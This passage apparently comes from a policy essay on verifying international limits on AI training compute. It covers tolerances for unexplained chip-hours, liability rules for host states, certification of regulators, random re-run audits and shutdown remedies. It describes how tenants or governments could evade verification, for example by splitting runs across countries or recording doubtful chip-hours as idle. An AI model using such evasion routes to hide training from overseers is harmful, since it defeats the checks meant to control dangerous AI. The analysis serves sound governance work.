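| 10^26 (revoked US order) | 70 million | 8% | None |

Leaving 5% of computing unexplained would therefore give comfortable assurance under a limit of 10^26 but almost none under the MIRI draft's limit. A requirement that states explain "95% of computing" would be arbitrary unless the percentage were based on the limit it was meant to enforce.

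The percentage also doesn't show how much computing is missing, because that depends on the size of the state. Seven million chip-hours, enough for a run of 10^25 operations, are 0.8% of the yearly capacity in this example but only 0.08% for a state with a million chips. The agreement should set the tolerance in chip-hours, which would be most demanding for the states with the most computing. It should also add up the gaps of all its members, since a customer could take a fifth of what it needed from each of five countries without exceeding any country's tolerance.

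Accounting for computing use every quarter would not help, because a customer can save an unfinished model in March and resume training it in April. Even the last row of the table is reassuring only for a one-year period, since the 5,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations after about 19 months. At 90% utilization instead of 40%, they would get there within nine months, so a cautious verifier would tolerate a smaller gap than the table implies is safe.

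The limit may fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that dangerous models may come to need less computing, which would let more companies break the rules and make enforcement more expensive. Each time the parties cut the limit tenfold, the tolerable gap would also shrink tenfold, even if the tools for closing it had not improved.

#### Where the gap lies

The source of the missing 5% matters as much as its size. The gap could come entirely from how the verifier counts. If the verifier assumes 50% utilization and the tenants, all working honestly, average 47.5%, then 5% of the expected chip-hours will appear to be missing.

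The gap could also come from one tenant that rented 5,000 connected chips and refused to open its records. That is by far the worst case, since those chips could have trained a large model together. If the same gap were spread over 500 tenants with ten unexplained chips each, each tenant's chips could perform only about 1.2 × 10^23 operations in a year. About eight tenants would have to act together to reach the MIRI limit, and about 80 to reach the EU threshold. Tenants could still coordinate on that scale, but the state could look for common owners.

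A state should therefore report its gap by site and customer, with the reason for each part, because a customer's refusal, expired logs and a utilization estimate that may be wrong require quite different responses.

### If the state must answer for the result

If the limit is 10^25 operations, the tolerance is 0.8%. Under a rule of result, a state with a 5% gap is in breach even if it has done everything a careful government would do.

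One advantage of the rule is that an accuser needs only the figures and doesn't have to argue about how hard the government tried. Another is that the government gains nothing by failing to investigate, since every chip-hour it leaves uninvestigated counts against it. Nuclear safeguards come fairly close to this rule, because the IAEA's board can report a state when inspectors are unable to verify its material.

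The rule would be hardest to meet for open economies that host foreign tenants. For example, two states might each have 100,000 chips. In the first, three domestic companies use all the chips, and the authority can explain all but 0.5% of the computing. In the second, equally competent officials explain the same share of domestic use, but foreign tenants rent 60,000 of the chips, and 8% of the computing on those chips stays unexplained because the records are abroad. The second state's total gap is therefore 5%, so it does not comply, while the first state does.

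One reply is that the host chose these tenants and earns money from them, so it could require them to deposit their logs in the country before they start, or charge more to those that refuse. This is reasonable for a rich state that can choose its customers, but harder on a country that has built an industry on hosting. The states with large AI companies would bear little of the burden and have the most influence over the text.

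A strict rule also gives a state a reason to falsify its figures. An official who has measured a gap of 5% but needs 0.8% will be tempted to record doubtful chip-hours as idle time. The false entry would itself be a breach, but it would have consequences only if an inspector discovered it. To get honest reports, an agreement has to make it safe for states to report gaps.

### If the state must only make proper efforts

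Under a rule of conduct, the state in the example has done nothing wrong. It required records, sent inspectors and questioned the tenants, and it can show all this.

The main objection is that a state could find out as little as possible and call that its best effort. It could pass a vague law, employ a few inspectors and send each tenant a polite letter. *Corfu Channel* showed that keeping a close watch can count against a government. Where the law punishes only what officials knew, or failed to do on an undefined standard, a state risks little by staying ignorant.

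Drafters can answer much of this by listing the steps a state must take. Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. A similar rule could apply to tenants. A state would have to cut off any large tenant that had not produced its records within, say, 30 days, and a state that let the tenant stay would be in breach even if the tenant was innocent. The parties could also compare host countries. If most countries with a similar mix of foreign tenants had gaps of about 1%, a country that reported 5% year after year would have to explain its methods.

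The list of steps is a rule of conduct, which is a sensible way to decide who deserves blame but a poor way to decide whether anybody is safe. The state may have carried out every step and still been misled by a customer. As with the "reasonable effort" clause for private nuclear research, the other parties would learn that the government had tried, but they would still face a possible six runs above the limit.

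### Certifying the regulator

Trager and colleagues propose that outsiders judge the state's regulatory system and leave oversight of individual companies and computing jobs to the state. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, checking that each government had put the standards into national law and could enforce them.

The model comes from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground a plane, but the US aviation authority can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. Ports may turn away or detain ships from states that fail shipping standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses 11 practical outcomes as well as written laws, and puts the weakest countries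 on a black or grey list.

For AI, the penalty would be the loss of trade. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries. Members might have to write these restrictions into their own law to be certified. A government that wanted to spare a friend would then have to change its law, whereas under most treaties a government has to decide to punish. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) places audits of this kind in the middle of a range that runs from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centers.

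Certification suits the state with the 5% gap better than the other rules. Auditors could look at how the gap arose, whether it was shrinking, and whether the authority had followed up on the largest unexplained customers. The state could keep its certificate while it worked on the problem. A small country could also ask the new organization to monitor its data centers and keep the power to impose penalties itself. That would largely answer the objection that poor hosts cannot afford inspectors.

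Yet a certified regulator can still miss a forbidden run. When an airline overseen by a certified regulator has a crash, investigators find the wreckage. A forbidden run leaves nothing so obvious, so auditors might go on certifying a regulator that had missed several. Auditors also find it easier to approve rules than to tell whether they work, as FATF's review of Malaysia showed. They should therefore pose as customers, as the shell-company researchers did, rather than rely on interviews with officials.

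Auditors also have little to certify against so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the rules on general-purpose AI address similar subjects but differ in almost everything else. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define which models they cover. Fifteen of them use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, and only the European Union and South Korea use a numerical threshold. An auditor could hardly assess how well the other governments count chip-hours, because their laws do not mention an amount of computing.

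Trager and colleagues designed the scheme for civilian AI only, excluding whatever a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Baker and colleagues add that the scheme is not meant to withstand a government's determined effort to cheat. It might work well between countries that mainly worry about careless companies, but it would do less for two rivals who worry about each other.

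### The state with perfect books

A government that directs its companies closely could more easily provide a complete account. It could order every operator to fill in the same form, settle any contradictions before submission and report a gap of zero. The open economy in the example would report a gap of 5% and a few disputes between operators and customers over the figures. Under a rule of result, the state-directed economy would easily win this comparison.

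A state whose figures all come from people who answer to its government would not prove more by explaining 100% of its computing than an open economy does by explaining 95%. Agreement among the state's figures would be weak evidence that they were true. The open economy's figures come from companies with different owners, some of them foreign, who would have to conspire to produce a false total, so its 95% may deserve more trust.

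Random checks can put an upper limit on how much computing a state could misreport when its records show no gaps. Suppose the verifier divides the year's chip-hours into equal blocks and re-runs 100 of them, chosen at random. If all 100 match the records and the test is reliable, the verifier can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the blocks are falsely reported. But 3% of 100,000 chips could still perform nearly 4 × 10^25 operations in a year, so the checks leave a gap even when the state reports none.

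The verifier would have to re-run about 370 blocks without finding a fault to bring the possible false share below 0.8%, and about 3,700 to meet the MIRI limit. With blocks of 1,000 chip-hours each, the larger number would keep a trusted cluster of about 430 chips busy all year. A serious agreement could afford that, but the cluster would first have to be built. Every declared block would be equally likely to be re-run, so the test would treat both kinds of economy alike. The open economy would still have to explain its 5%, but its rival could no longer pass just by reporting zero.

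Whistleblowing is the layer of verification that depends most on the kind of state. An engineer who reports a forbidden run risks her career in a country with independent courts and many employers, but she may risk prison where the state controls the courts and the employers. Baker and colleagues propose compulsory visits for this case and also suggest offering whistleblowers asylum, but a government hiding a run would have strong reasons to refuse both.

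### What inspectors would learn about everyone else

A better explanation also reveals more. Trager and colleagues mention the belief that some states have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, and expect that countries with weaker AI industries might try to learn AI secrets the same way. A company that rents its chips abroad would have to worry about both its host government and the inspectors' government.

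Certification would protect trade secrets well by keeping foreigners away from the companies. National regulators would deal with the firms, and outsiders would examine only the regulators. But the other parties would then have to trust a government they may suspect. A building under divided control that released only a pass or fail result would protect the secrets without requiring that trust, but so far it exists only as a design.

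Until it exists, the parties will have to choose how much exposure to accept, which can differ between customers. Baker and colleagues would exempt customers with small amounts of data, after checking the identities of a sample to confirm that they were small. A hospital could then keep its records closed, but a tenant with thousands of connected chips could not. If the tenant could not accept the terms, it could buy its own chips and answer to its own government.

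### Blame and remedy

An agreement could combine several rules. It could require results where the state has full control: a correct count of the chips, a law on records, and an honest report of the gap in its explanation. For tracing tenants, it could require listed steps instead, and it could use certification for data centers too small to inspect individually.

For the remaining 5%, it would help to separate the remedy from the blame. A gap above the tolerance could bring consequences even if the state had done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues set out a sequence: a request for clarification, a focused investigation of the doubtful sites or customers, more intrusive checks than usual, a temporary shutdown, and partial penalties. They recommend that a standing commission of experts handle the early stages quietly, as in past arms control. If the host had acted in good faith, the process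 would probably go no further than the investigation.

Switching chips off is the only measure certain to work on declared capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten regard it as the reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. In the example, the state would have to reduce its gap from 5% to 0.8%, so it could switch off the chips used by tenants that refused to answer, about 4,200 chips in all, and keep them off until those tenants answered. The state would lose the income from those chips, and the tenants would have a strong reason to cooperate.

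The shutdown would only prevent later violations. To find a forbidden model that a tenant had already trained, the investigators would still need the tenant's records and engineers.
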